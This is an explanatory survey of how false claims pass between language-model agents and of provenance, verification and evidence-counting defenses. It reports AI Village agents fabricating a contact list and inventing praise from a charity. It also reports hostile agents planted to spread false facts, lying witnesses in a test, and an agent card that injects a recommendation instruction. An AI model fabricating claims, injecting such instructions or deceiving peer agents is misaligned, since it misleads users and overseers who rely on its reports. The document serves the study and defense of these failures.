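# Verification and provenance defenses against false claims passed between language-model agents

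## How false claims pass between agents, and what a defense can check

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model programs, called agents, that exchange messages to produce one result, such as a report, a piece of software or the answer to a question. Each agent builds on what the others wrote, usually with no way of telling whether it is true. A false statement from one agent can spread through the group and reach the final result, by then worded more confidently and with no trace of where it began. Builders defend against this with verification, which means checking a statement against evidence, and provenance, which is the record of where the statement came from and which agents passed it on.

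### Agents, messages and arrangements

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model plus software that runs it in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web search, a file or a program, observes the outcome and plans again. Experimenters often use the word more loosely. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026), an agent is a single call to a model, without lasting memory, that reads a text and writes a summary for the next agent. Here, "agent" means what these uses have in common: a language model with a role and instructions, often with tools, that reads and sends messages.

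A message is the text that one agent sends to another, together with its labels. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sender, receiver, task, round and time among these labels. Ordinary networked programs exchange data in fixed formats, which makes many kinds of damage easy to detect. But agents write to each other in plain language, and a message with half its evidence missing still reads well. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged messages in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Among the runs that failed after part of the content went missing, 76.2% showed no immediate warning sign.

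Suppose five agents write a briefing on a city's bridges. A planner divides up the work, a reader goes through the documents, an analyst draws conclusions, a writer drafts the text and an editor finishes it. The reader's source gives 1937 as the year one bridge opened, but the reader reports 1973. The analyst works out that the bridge is a little over fifty years old, when it is actually nearly ninety, and concludes that it has decades of service left. The writer then advises the city that replacement can wait. No agent after the reader looks at the source, and the finished briefing may not contain the year 1973.

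How far the wrong year spreads depends partly on which agents read which others' output. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next, so the analyst sees only the date the reader reported. The claim can also change as it is passed along. Cao and Dou sent claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts down a chain of five small models from different developers. The share of outputs that still meant the same as the original claim fell from 93.5% after the first model to 31.3% after the fifth. More than half of that drop came at the step where Mistral 7B took over, so the length of the chain doesn't fully explain it.

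In a star, a coordinator gives out the tasks and collects the answers. A coordinator that asks two readers for the date may get both 1937 and 1973 and look into the discrepancy. One that asks a single reader and accepts its answer will pass that reader's error to every other agent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw a planted error quickly take over such hub-centered groups. The third common arrangement is all-to-all discussion, in which every agent sees every message. Researchers call it a debate when the agents argue over several rounds and then vote or settle on a common answer.

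Nobody has settled which arrangement is safest. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each group produce errors, using the now old models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, by 10.5% in flat groups (where all agents talk both ways) and by only 5.5% in hierarchies, which resemble the star arrangement. Two years later, Zhou and colleagues found that flat groups did far better than the others under communication faults, completing 53.0% of their tasks, against 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

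The two studies tested different faults, which explains much of the difference in their results. Huang and colleagues had an agent send wrong content, and they credit the hierarchy's result to a top agent that sees several answers to the same subtask. Zhou and colleagues lost, delayed or damaged messages, and their flat groups did well mainly where the needed evidence could arrive by another path. In both studies, the better arrangement gave some agent a second version of the information. Looking for that in a design seems more useful than looking at whether the design is hierarchical or flat.

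### Where a false claim starts

The year 1973 could have entered the briefing through an honest error, if the reader swapped two digits. A more serious case comes from the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models have their own computers and share a group chat. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that OpenAI's model o3 made up a 93-person contact list while the agents were organizing an event. Every other agent believed the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. Tekofsky calls such episodes existence proofs, meaning they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is. Her team also went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intent to fabricate something and then did so. Most false claims in the Village were apparently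 not planned, as far as written reasoning can show.

False claims that come from honest error are the easiest to defend against. The true record exists, or in the contact list example plainly doesn't, and the sender does nothing to hide this, but someone has to open the document to catch the error.

Opening the document doesn't help if the document itself is wrong, as it would be if the reader had faithfully copied 1973 from a web page with a misprint. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using agents that all followed the rules, some of which had received a false passage. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an irrelevant passage typically lowered it by at most 0.06. When one of three agents had read the false passage, a debate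 was never significantly better than a majority vote among three samples of the model that had not communicated.

A defense against a bad source needs a second source that does not derive from the first. It should not lower its trust in the agent that read the bad source, since that agent did its job. The bad source may also be an attack. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers plant documents in the collections that fact-checking systems search. A deliberate falsehood can then enter a group even when every agent in it is honest.

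The remaining possibility is a hostile agent that somebody has set up to get 1973 into the briefing. It can invent a source, send accurate reports until the others rely on it, or tell the analyst one thing and the editor another. A defense has to fetch the evidence independently of the sender, and may have to block the sender.

Much of the early evidence that false claims spread between agents came from work on hostile agents. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (July 2024), Ju, Wang and colleagues trained one agent to argue persuasively, altered its parameters to plant a false fact, and put it in a chat room with honest agents. The honest agents never gave the planted answer on their own, but after the chat they gave it for 38% to 51% of the facts in one test set, depending on the model. Agents that later looked things up in the stored chat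 also repeated the falsehood in 27% to 51% of cases. Ju and colleagues called for "guardian" agents and fact-checking tools, and in August 2024 Huang and colleagues tested an Inspector, an extra agent that reviews and corrects the others' messages. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a loop in which honest agents accept, remember and republish a fabricated claim, which can keep the belief going after the fabricators have left.

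In the 2024 attack, the false fact was stored in the altered agent's model, so the agent was not lying in any ordinary sense. Someone searching its reasoning for signs of deceit would probably find none. An analyst would see the same message, with 1973 in it, whether the cause was a slip, a misprint or a deliberate attack. Most defenses therefore check the claim first and consider the motive later.

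### Claims, adoption and entailment

An atomic claim is the smallest statement in a message that can be true or false by itself. "The bridge opened in 1973 and carries four lanes" contains two, and only the year is wrong. A defense that judges the whole sentence must either reject the correct lane count or accept the wrong year. Cao and Dou split text automatically at sentence boundaries, semicolons, line breaks and joined clauses. This takes little compute but is rough. If "it carries four lanes" is separated from its paragraph, a checker can't determine what "it" refers to.

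An agent adopts a received claim when it uses the claim as a premise of its own output. Xie and colleagues give two ways this can happen. The output may logically imply the claim, or its conclusion may depend on the claim, so that removing or negating the claim would make the conclusion fail. The writer's advice that replacement can wait depends on the claim in this second way. It mentions no year, but it would no longer hold if the year were 1937. An editor's note that "the reader gives 1973, which I could not confirm" mentions the claim without adopting it. A text search for "1973" would wrongly flag the editor's note and miss the writer's advice.

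Becker and colleagues measure adoption more narrowly, as the probability that an agent holds another agent's answer one turn after disagreeing with it. This works well for questions with short answers, but it would not detect the hidden premise in the writer's advice.

An entailment check is a model's judgment of whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. A source that reads "opened to traffic in 1937" contradicts the claim "opened in 1973". It leaves the claim "carries four lanes" open if it never mentions lanes. Cao and Dou use a small classifier that returns a probability for each of the three outcomes, and they count a claim as supported when the probability of support is at least 0.50. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the software retrieves the cited content itself and compares exact values mechanically. A separate model call judges claims that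 need interpretation. It receives only the claim and the cited content, so the sender's other arguments can't influence the judgment. If the software can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim.

The errors a checker can catch depend on which text it compares a message with. Xie and colleagues distinguish a factuality error, which contradicts the reference facts for the task, from a faithfulness error, which contradicts or goes beyond the evidence an agent had in front of it. The reader committed both. The analyst committed only a factuality error, because its evidence was the reader's message, which gave 1973. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents did, also counts messages between agents as evidence, alongside retrieved documents and tool outputs. A checker that compares each message only with the one before it can catch the reader's error,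 but if it misses that error, it can pass every later message that repeats it.

### Three questions about a claim

A defense can check whether evidence supports a claim, where the claim came from, and how reliable its sender has been. Cao and Dou sort earlier research along similar lines, into support from external sources, changes in claims as they are passed on, and trust between agents. Each check fails in different cases, so the easiest one is not enough on its own.

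A false claim can have supporting evidence. Ju and colleagues gave the model Vicuna 7B a false answer and found that it accepted the answer for 47.7% of the facts in one test set. When another agent had written false but coherent evidence for the answer, acceptance rose to 87.1%. (Gemma 7B accepted 96% of the falsehoods even without evidence.) An entailment check could correctly find that such evidence supports the claim. The evidence is suspect because it came from the side making the claim. A claim can also be true without support, as it would be if the reader had lost its document and reported 1937 from memory. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), on reconstructing events from agents' logs, accordingly treats correctness and support as separate things to evaluate.

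Knowing where a claim came from also doesn't establish that the source supports it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes another AI Village episode, in which agents had built a tool for finding welfare benefits and were promoting it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent rejections to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, told the group that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 recorded this in the same memory file as the rejection it had received. Over dozens of emails, its version grew into a claim that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. The agents could trace the claim to a real email from a real charity to a known recipient, but the email didn't support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore treats "cited" and "supported" as separate relations between a source and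 a claim.

A sender's good record can fail in the same way. Until then, Tekofsky had considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most reliable and truthful-seeming agent in the Village. But in its emails about the same tool, it invented praise from Heifer, including a remark on the tool's potential for addiction recovery programs. Its record came from other kinds of work and did not carry over to promotional email.

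An agent with a bad record can still send true reports. In a test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. If that rate is below 100%, some of the lying scout's reports are accurate, and ignoring that scout entirely discards them. General suspicion therefore can't replace asking all three questions. Anthropic also ran a task in which a group could reach the right answer only by believing the one member that held the decisive fact, and an agent that had learned only to doubt its peers would do worse there.

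## Attaching source and evidence to each claim

An agent can find out where a claim came from only if that information is passed along with the claim. In the bridge briefing, the writer receives the analyst's conclusions, but the document that gives 1937 stays with the reader. Provenance defenses therefore send every claim with a record of its source.

### The record and its fields

The procedure starts by splitting a message into atomic claims. Each claim gets a record with its originating agent, its source, the passage that serves as evidence, a support status and a transmission history. The next agent receives the claim and record together and returns both with its own output. A program then compares the returned record with the one it sent to detect changed or missing fields.

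For the year in the briefing, the record might look like this when it reaches the writer:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bridge opened in 1973. |
| Originating agent | Reader |
| Source | City bridge register, entry for this bridge |
| Evidence text | "Opened to traffic in 1937." |
| Support status | Contradicted |
| Transmission history | Reader → analyst → writer |

The error is now visible because the year in the claim differs from the year in the evidence. But this works only if the evidence text is an accurate copy of the document. A reader that wrote out the passage itself might well have swapped the digits there too.

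The analyst's conclusion that the bridge is a little over fifty years old is a new claim and needs its own record, which should point back to the reader's claim. These linked records form a lineage graph, which some defenses use to block claims. The links also let a checker notice when two agents' reports come from the same document.

To decide how much of the document belongs in the evidence field, software can apply the definition in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026). A set of sentences counts as the provenance of an answer if the model produces the same answer when given only those sentences and the question. The set is minimal if dropping any one sentence changes the answer. In the bridge example, a minimal set would keep the sentence with the opening date and leave out the one about lanes. However, a model that misreads 1937 as 1973 may misread it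 again during the test, and the sentence would then pass as provenance for the wrong year. The evidence field would at least show the right sentence next to the wrong claim, where an entailment check or a person could catch the mismatch.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) uses a claim's transmission history to judge how far to trust it. The method borrows from the study of hadith, reports about the prophet Muhammad that scholars judge partly by the chain of people who passed them down. It grades each agent in the claim's chain and sets trust in the whole chain at the level of the lowest-graded agent, unless the claim has other corroboration.

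### A test with five small models

Cao and Dou tested such records against their text-only chain, in which fewer than a third of the outputs kept the original meaning. They used only claims labeled "not enough info" from FEVER, a fact-checking collection of 185,445 claims with labels based on Wikipedia. Each claim passed through five stages. In some runs one model handled all five, and in others the claim went from Qwen3 8B to Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, always in that order. Cao and Dou told every agent to write a concise verified summary for the next one, and ran each claim three times with different random seeds. They don't state how many claims they used, but their percentages are consistent with 500.

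In the baseline, an agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other runs, it received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these as JSON, a text format with named fields. A classifier then tested whether each output implied the original claim and whether the claim implied the output. If both were true, the output counted as equivalent. If only the first was true, the agent had expanded the claim. Cao and Dou set the classifier's thresholds on 145 outputs, using labels that a language model had assigned and a person had corrected.

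The table gives the results at the fifth stage. The single-model columns show averages over the five models, and the last row is the average share of each output that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports.

| Output at stage five | One model, text only | One model, records | Mixed chain, text only | Mixed chain, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
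| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Original claim lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported share | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

The agents handled the records less reliably than the claims. An output passed only if it was valid JSON containing a claim, its status, source and evidence matched what the agent had received, and its transmission history fitted the current stage. When every stage used the same model, between 84.32% and 93.57% of outputs passed, depending on the stage. In the chain of mixed models, nearly all outputs passed at the first three stages, but only 64.60% passed at the Mistral stage.

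The check compares each output only with what that agent received, so the 99.93% score for Granite, the last model, doesn't show that records survived the whole chain. Every chain had to go through Mistral, so at most 64.60% of them kept a complete record from start to finish. Mistral preserved the claim's meaning in 95.80% of its outputs, so in at least 31% it passed on an equivalent claim with a damaged record. A later agent would have no reason to suspect a problem from the wording.

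### Why the gain may be smaller than it looks

Cao and Dou state that their framework neither verifies claims nor blocks them. The agents had instructions to write a "verified" summary but no means of verifying it. Equivalence to the original is a good result only if the original is worth preserving. With the incorrect year 1973, the framework would pass on the error almost perfectly. It would help if the claim's support status also reached the writer, who could then see that nothing backed the date.

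The structured format itself also seems likely to account for a good part of the gain. An agent asked to summarize a sentence has a reason to reword it, but one filling in a claim field can copy it. In the mixed chain with records, every output of the first three models was equivalent to the original, with a measured drift in meaning of 0.000, as would be expected if the models were copying. A chain that passed the claim in JSON with no source, evidence or status would separate the effect of the format from the effect of those fields. Cao and Dou didn't run one, and they leave the contribution of single components to future work.

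*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) found that structure alone did little when agents handed work to each other, though it studied users' requirements rather than factual claims. Agents with structured hand-offs violated requirements in 56.2% of cases, against 62.5% and 75.0% for the comparison hand-offs in two conditions. The gain came from deterministic checking, in which ordinary code compares an action with the requirement. This is compatible with the earlier evidence for structure if a fixed format helps preserve wording along a chain of agents but doesn't make them act on it.

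Cao and Dou's agents also had an easy task because they only had to relay a claim. The analyst in the bridge briefing has to draw conclusions, and preserving the year does not guarantee that a conclusion will carry a proper record. The experiment also did not include a hostile agent, which could have passed all the checks by filling every field with consistent falsehoods.

Even an accurate warning in the record may not change what an agent does. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials on twelve models to see how they treat outside answers. In logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. The models had made those judgments themselves, so an attached label might work better. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that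 an agent won't use a claim just because it can read the label "unsupported".

### Who writes the record

When a language model fills in the evidence field, it generates the quotation as it would any other text, so it can misquote the source. Software can avoid this by storing each passage when an agent opens the document. The agent then gives only the passage's identifier, and the program attaches the stored text. The agent may still write 1973 in the claim when the stored text has 1937, or point to the wrong passage, but it can't change the stored text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes records by how a system produces them (provenance origin) and how they are protected against later changes (trace assurance).

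*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's assertions and an attacker's instructions go through the same channel. Hostile text in a document can induce the agent to say it has checked something when it hasn't. Every field in a model-written record has this weakness, including the one for support status.

*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each result carries the name of the agent that produced it, the model version, a confidence score and a verification status. It also tests what happens when such a field is wrong. A model combined the opinions of three small models on 15 tasks, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The answers averaged 7.65 with accurate records and 7.85 with none. When Prakash raised one agent's confidence to 0.99 and marked its output as verified, the average fell to 6.85. With only 15 tasks and widely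 scattered grades, a drop of one point could be chance. Accurate records didn't raise the average, so the experiment gives little reason to pass on confidence scores that nobody has checked.

*PCM* (2026), a design for proof-carrying messages, builds on software-written records. Software outside the model logs what the agent does. When the agent sends a message, the software attaches the log entries that back each claim, with cryptographic proofs that the entries belong to the log. The receiver checks the entries and proofs without contacting the sender and marks each claim proven, unproven or failed. This suits claims about events, such as that a program passed its tests or that a refund went out. In the bridge example, a log could show that the reader fetched the register and received text containing 1937, but not that the register is right.

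Matching a log entry to a claim is also difficult because two programs can interpret the same network address, such as 0127.0.0.1, as pointing to different machines. A sender and receiver that interpret the address differently could disagree on whether the entry proves the claim.

A research system can also add sources at the end, using a citation agent that looks for a passage to support each claim in the finished report. The other agents then don't have to track sources, and a builder can add the citation agent without changing the rest of the system. But the citation agent may cite a passage that the claim didn't come from, because it only looks for one that fits. If the reader mistakenly reports the opening year as 1973 and some web page has the same misprint, the citation agent may cite that page as the source. Records made at the time of reading avoid this problem, although every later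 agent has to preserve them.

### Signatures and attested identity

A digital signature is a short code that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message hasn't changed since it was signed. According to *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), a signature certifies that the sender knew a certain key. The bridge opened in 1937. If the reader signs the claim that it opened in 1973, the writer can be sure that the claim came from whoever holds the reader's key and that the analyst didn't alter it, but can't tell from the signature that the date is wrong.

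Signatures matter when someone may tamper with messages in transit. In *Signed but Not Safe*, a checker without signatures enforced a forged requirement. But rewording signed text breaks the signature, so agents must pass on a signed claim word for word, alongside any summary or comment they write about it.

Current protocols sign much less than this. The most prominent one for agents from different organizations is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file with its name, description, skills and address. Version 1.0 specifies how to sign the card, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the steps. The provider puts the card into a standard form, with fixed spacing and field order, and signs the result. The client rebuilds the same form and checks the signature with the provider's key. It must decide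 separately whether to trust the organization behind that key.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) stress in *We Have All the Cards* that card signatures are optional and that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about the agent. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, so public use was still small. Two annotators judged 27 of these suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained a sentence telling other agents to make its product their top recommendation for cryptocurrency analysis.

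A2A authenticates only the neighboring agent, which is the bigger gap for a claim that passes through several agents. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the specification and found that identity does not carry over from one delegation to the next. The writer could confirm that a message came from the analyst but would have only the analyst's word that the year came from the reader. According to Prakash's comparison in *LDP*, A2A also attaches no provenance to a result beyond whether the task was completed. The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't cover delegation between agents, and the Agent Network Protocol mainly helps agents find each other. Builders who want a record for each claim have to add it themselves.

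An attested identity adds a third party that vouches for the agent. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a central registry signs an identity card that links an agent's identifier to its public key and the maximum permissions it can ever have. The identifier reflects who developed the agent, which code it runs and where it runs. A receiver can then tell which registered agent it is dealing with, although an operator may still change the agent's model without changing its identity.

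A third party could also vouch for how good an agent is. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated a router that assigns tasks among ten agents, three of which exaggerate their quality. When the router relied on the agents' own scores, it always picked an exaggerator, and the average quality was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 when it picked at random. The self-reported scores led to worse choices than no information, which Prakash calls the provenance paradox. The paradox occurred in 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, mainly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount.

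Routing by attested scores reached 0.95, but the simulation gave the router each agent's true quality. The result therefore shows the value of perfect attestation, which Prakash built no system to provide. The result was less striking in a small test with three versions of Anthropic's Claude models, on ten tasks graded from 1 to 10, where self-reported scores led to 8.90 and both attested scores and random choice led to 9.30. The case against relying on self-reported quality is fairly good, at least where agents benefit from exaggerating. It is still unclear whether real attestation would beat random choice.

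### What existing systems record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do. Together, the systems in these works record instructions, searches, retrieved documents, tool calls, memory operations and messages between agents. The survey separates what influenced an output from what supports it, because a log of influences is easy to mistake for evidence. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any evidence for it.

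Few of the reviewed systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as verification, debugging and error recovery. Few report tamper-evident records or records attested by a third party. The survey also catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete provenance chain. It collected works by following citations from 15 starting works, without an independent second reviewer, so it may have missed some. Seventeen of the 71 works were preprints without peer review, concentrated in the areas where the survey found the largest gaps.

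A complete test of the bridge briefing would have to follow the year from the register through all five agents to the advice on replacement, checking at each step whether the record was intact and whether the evidence supported the claim. Cao and Dou's experiment checks only whether the record was intact, one stage at a time, for claims that no agent had to reason from.

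## Telling independent evidence from repetition

A record of origin is most useful when several agents agree. Suppose a coordinator asks three agents when the bridge opened, and all three answer 1973. If the reader misread the city register, and the analyst and the writer both took the year from the reader, all three answers come from one mistake.

### What a repeated report is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability on evidence. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the coordinator starts with even odds that 1973 is correct, and the reader's report has a ratio of 4, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

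If two more agents had looked the year up in unrelated sources of the same quality, the ratios would multiply to 64, raising the probability to 98.5%. But agents that only repeat the reader would have said 1973 whether or not it was right, so each of their messages has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 80%. A coordinator that counts the reader's report three times estimates the chance of error at about 1.5% when it is 20%.

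In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calls the shared upstream evidence an evidence root and proves that, in general, the text of the reports isn't enough to determine whether they share one. If two agents that are each right 70% of the time give identical reports, the claim has a 70% probability of being true when one report is a copy, and 84.5% when the agents worked independently. A rule that uses only the reports must assign the same probability in both cases, so it has to be wrong in at least one.

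In a middle case, several agents each read the same document for themselves. Their separate readings help catch reading errors, but more readings cannot correct an error in the document. In Bara's model, *m* reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent reports, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated a fictional company's revenue from short memos. With one report, a method that treats all reports as independent gave 95% intervals that contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports on the same memo, the intervals contained the true revenue in only 26.3% of cases, because they had narrowed while the estimates had barely improved. For a method that accounted for the shared memo, this rate stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%. When each of 16 reports had its own memo, the rate was 92.7%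 for both methods. Bara's estimates imply that 32 readings of one memo were about as informative as 1.2 independent reports, partly because runs of one model tend to misread a memo in the same way.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. The table shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth as evidence, and the resulting probability if the prior odds are even.

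| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1 | 65.0% |

Counting every source exactly once is therefore right for copies and too cautious for separate readings.

### Counting roots instead of messages

Suppose the coordinator now has four messages. The reader, the analyst and the writer say 1973, and a second reader says 1937, citing a newspaper report of the opening. The coordinator, or a program working for it, can proceed as follows:

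1. Trace each message back through its provenance record to the first document or observation. Three messages lead to the register and one to the newspaper.
2. Merge the messages that share a root, keeping any details that only one of them contains.
3. Within each group, mark which agent saw the evidence first-hand and which agents passed it on. Only the reader opened the register.
4. Weigh the groups against each other, ignoring how many messages each contains.

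Suppose these two years are the only candidates, and each message has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the year it gives. Counting messages then puts the probability of 1973 at 94%. Counting roots puts it at 50%, so the coordinator should have someone open the register again.

A real message can mix repetition with new evidence. The analyst might repeat the register's date and also report a date found on a plaque. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) handles this by requiring that exactly one report introduce each root. A pure relay introduces none, while a mixed report can inherit old roots and add a new one. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) counts two claims as independent only if each has at least one recognized root and they share none, so a claim of unknown origin can't corroborate anything, however many agents repeat it.

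Roots also depend on the claim. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. Two newspapers might copy the bridge's opening date from the same press release but each do their own traffic count. A program that merges whole documents would throw away one of the counts.

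Liu and colleagues measured what such grouping errors do to four small models. They gave the models the same 160 words of argument, either as one record or as four. Splitting text from a single document into four records added 10 to 33 percentage points to the probability the models gave the answer that the text favored. Packing text from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. The models' answers depended partly on the number of records, so a program that groups text badly can change the answer even when the evidence is the same.

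Telling the model to count each source once would be simpler than using the program. Shao and colleagues tried this after telling the models exactly how strongly the reports depended on each other. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. When told to count each source once, they did so, and their answers were about 21 percentage points off (root mean square) where the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated three pure copies as almost three separate reports. The instruction improved its answers on copies but worsened them on independent reports. In a working group of agents, nobody knows the correlations, so the near-perfect scores are probably a best case.

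Telling a model that reports are copies can also fail, because the model may still accept false claims or may reject true ones. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models three identical news reports of a false claim about an invented person, with a note saying that all three reprinted one wire story. Phi4 still accepted 82% of these claims, against 90% without the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all of the false claims, but with the note it also rejected every true claim about invented people. Merging the reports before the model sees them avoids relying on how it responds to such a note.

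### Shared roots that nobody recorded

A provenance record usually ends at the document an agent opened, and that document may be a copy. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. Three agents that cite three newspapers can therefore be citing one wire story. Going from one report to three reprints under different outlets' names raised the share of false claims that two small models accepted, from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4.

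One defense looks for chains of copied reports and shows the model only the earliest report in each chain. A detector that compares five-word sequences linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. The defense therefore also checks what share of a report's names, dates and figures are new compared with an earlier report on the same subject. If the share is below 40%, it treats the later report as a copy.

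They then inserted claims into real articles. Keeping only one report per chain cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57% to 9% for reprints and from 67% to 14% for reworded copies. When the rewriter also invented details, the share fell only to 34%. The figure for reprints makes the method look better than it is, because the same detector had selected those reprints. Phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

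The test of names and figures works poorly on ordinary journalism. In the natural sample, it recognized only 17% of articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because a reporter who reworks a press release usually adds names and figures. Comparing reports by overall similarity can also fail, because style can affect the result more than the number of roots does. When Bara grouped reports by the similarity of their stated reasons, changing the style of those reasons shifted the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while changing the true number of roots from one to four shifted it by 0.04.

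Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), from research on combining databases, observes that two independent sources rarely give the same false value. If two agents both change 1937 to 1973, they probably have a common source, whereas they may both report 1937 because it is right. Because the method doesn't start with the true values, it alternates between estimating them, estimating each source's accuracy and estimating which sources copied from which. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method works poorly when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes.

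All of these methods look for copying, so they can miss agents that coordinate a lie without copying each other. When two separate sources agreed on a false claim, phi4 accepted it 62% of the time when shown all reports and 61% when shown one per chain. An agent can also hide that reports share an origin by naming a false one. Kawada and Kellis warn that if a message gets extra weight from a source named only in its text, anyone who controls the text can claim that weight.

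### One witness's word against another's

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far of how a false root spreads through a group. The test, ForesightSafety-TIDE, uses 120 stories in which people move an object from place to place. Five agents each see only some of the moves, and the group has to work out where the object ended up. No agent can tell from its own view alone, but the four agents other than the key witness always have enough evidence between them.

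In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry and moves to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move. In the honest run, Hannah reports it. In the paired run, she claims that the turnip then went back to the bottle. Lucas tells the truth in both runs, and everything else is the same. Other stories use subtler lies, in which the key witness claims to have watched longer than it did or presents an old report as the latest one.

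The agents vote privately before seeing any testimony, after reading it, and after each of three rounds of discussion. They may answer "unknown". Yan and colleagues ran an honest and a lying version of every story with groups built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, for 360 runs of each version. The table shows the final votes of the four agents other than the key witness, where a majority means at least three.

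| Final outcome | Honest runs | Lying runs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true place | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the false place | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| No consensus, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.50% | 42.22% |
| Majority for some other place | 0.56% | 0.28% |

Grok-4.5 did best in the honest runs and worst in the lying ones, so skill at pooling evidence gave no protection.

The agents had some help telling independent evidence from repetition. Their testimony came on labeled cards, with rules against double counting. For example, hearing about a move didn't make an agent a witness to it, and a summary of an agent's own sightings didn't count as new evidence. In the second round, the agents also had instructions to compare how independent the sources were. Even so, Yan and colleagues found that among the three agents who had not seen the last move, the share of statements that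 adopted the liar's testimony rose to 70.7%, compared with 25.4% for the honest witness, although the agents cited both testimonies about equally often.

The false testimony also spread further than the true testimony. Of the agents whose first statement drew only on the true testimony, 82.87% had taken up the false one by the second round, while 38.31% of those who started with only the false testimony had taken up the true one. Among agents that had taken up both, fewer than 45% voted for the true place. Agents increasingly quoted each other, and by the third round statements based only on the false testimony were on average 2.66 steps from the original testimony, compared with 1.33 for statements based only on the true testimony.

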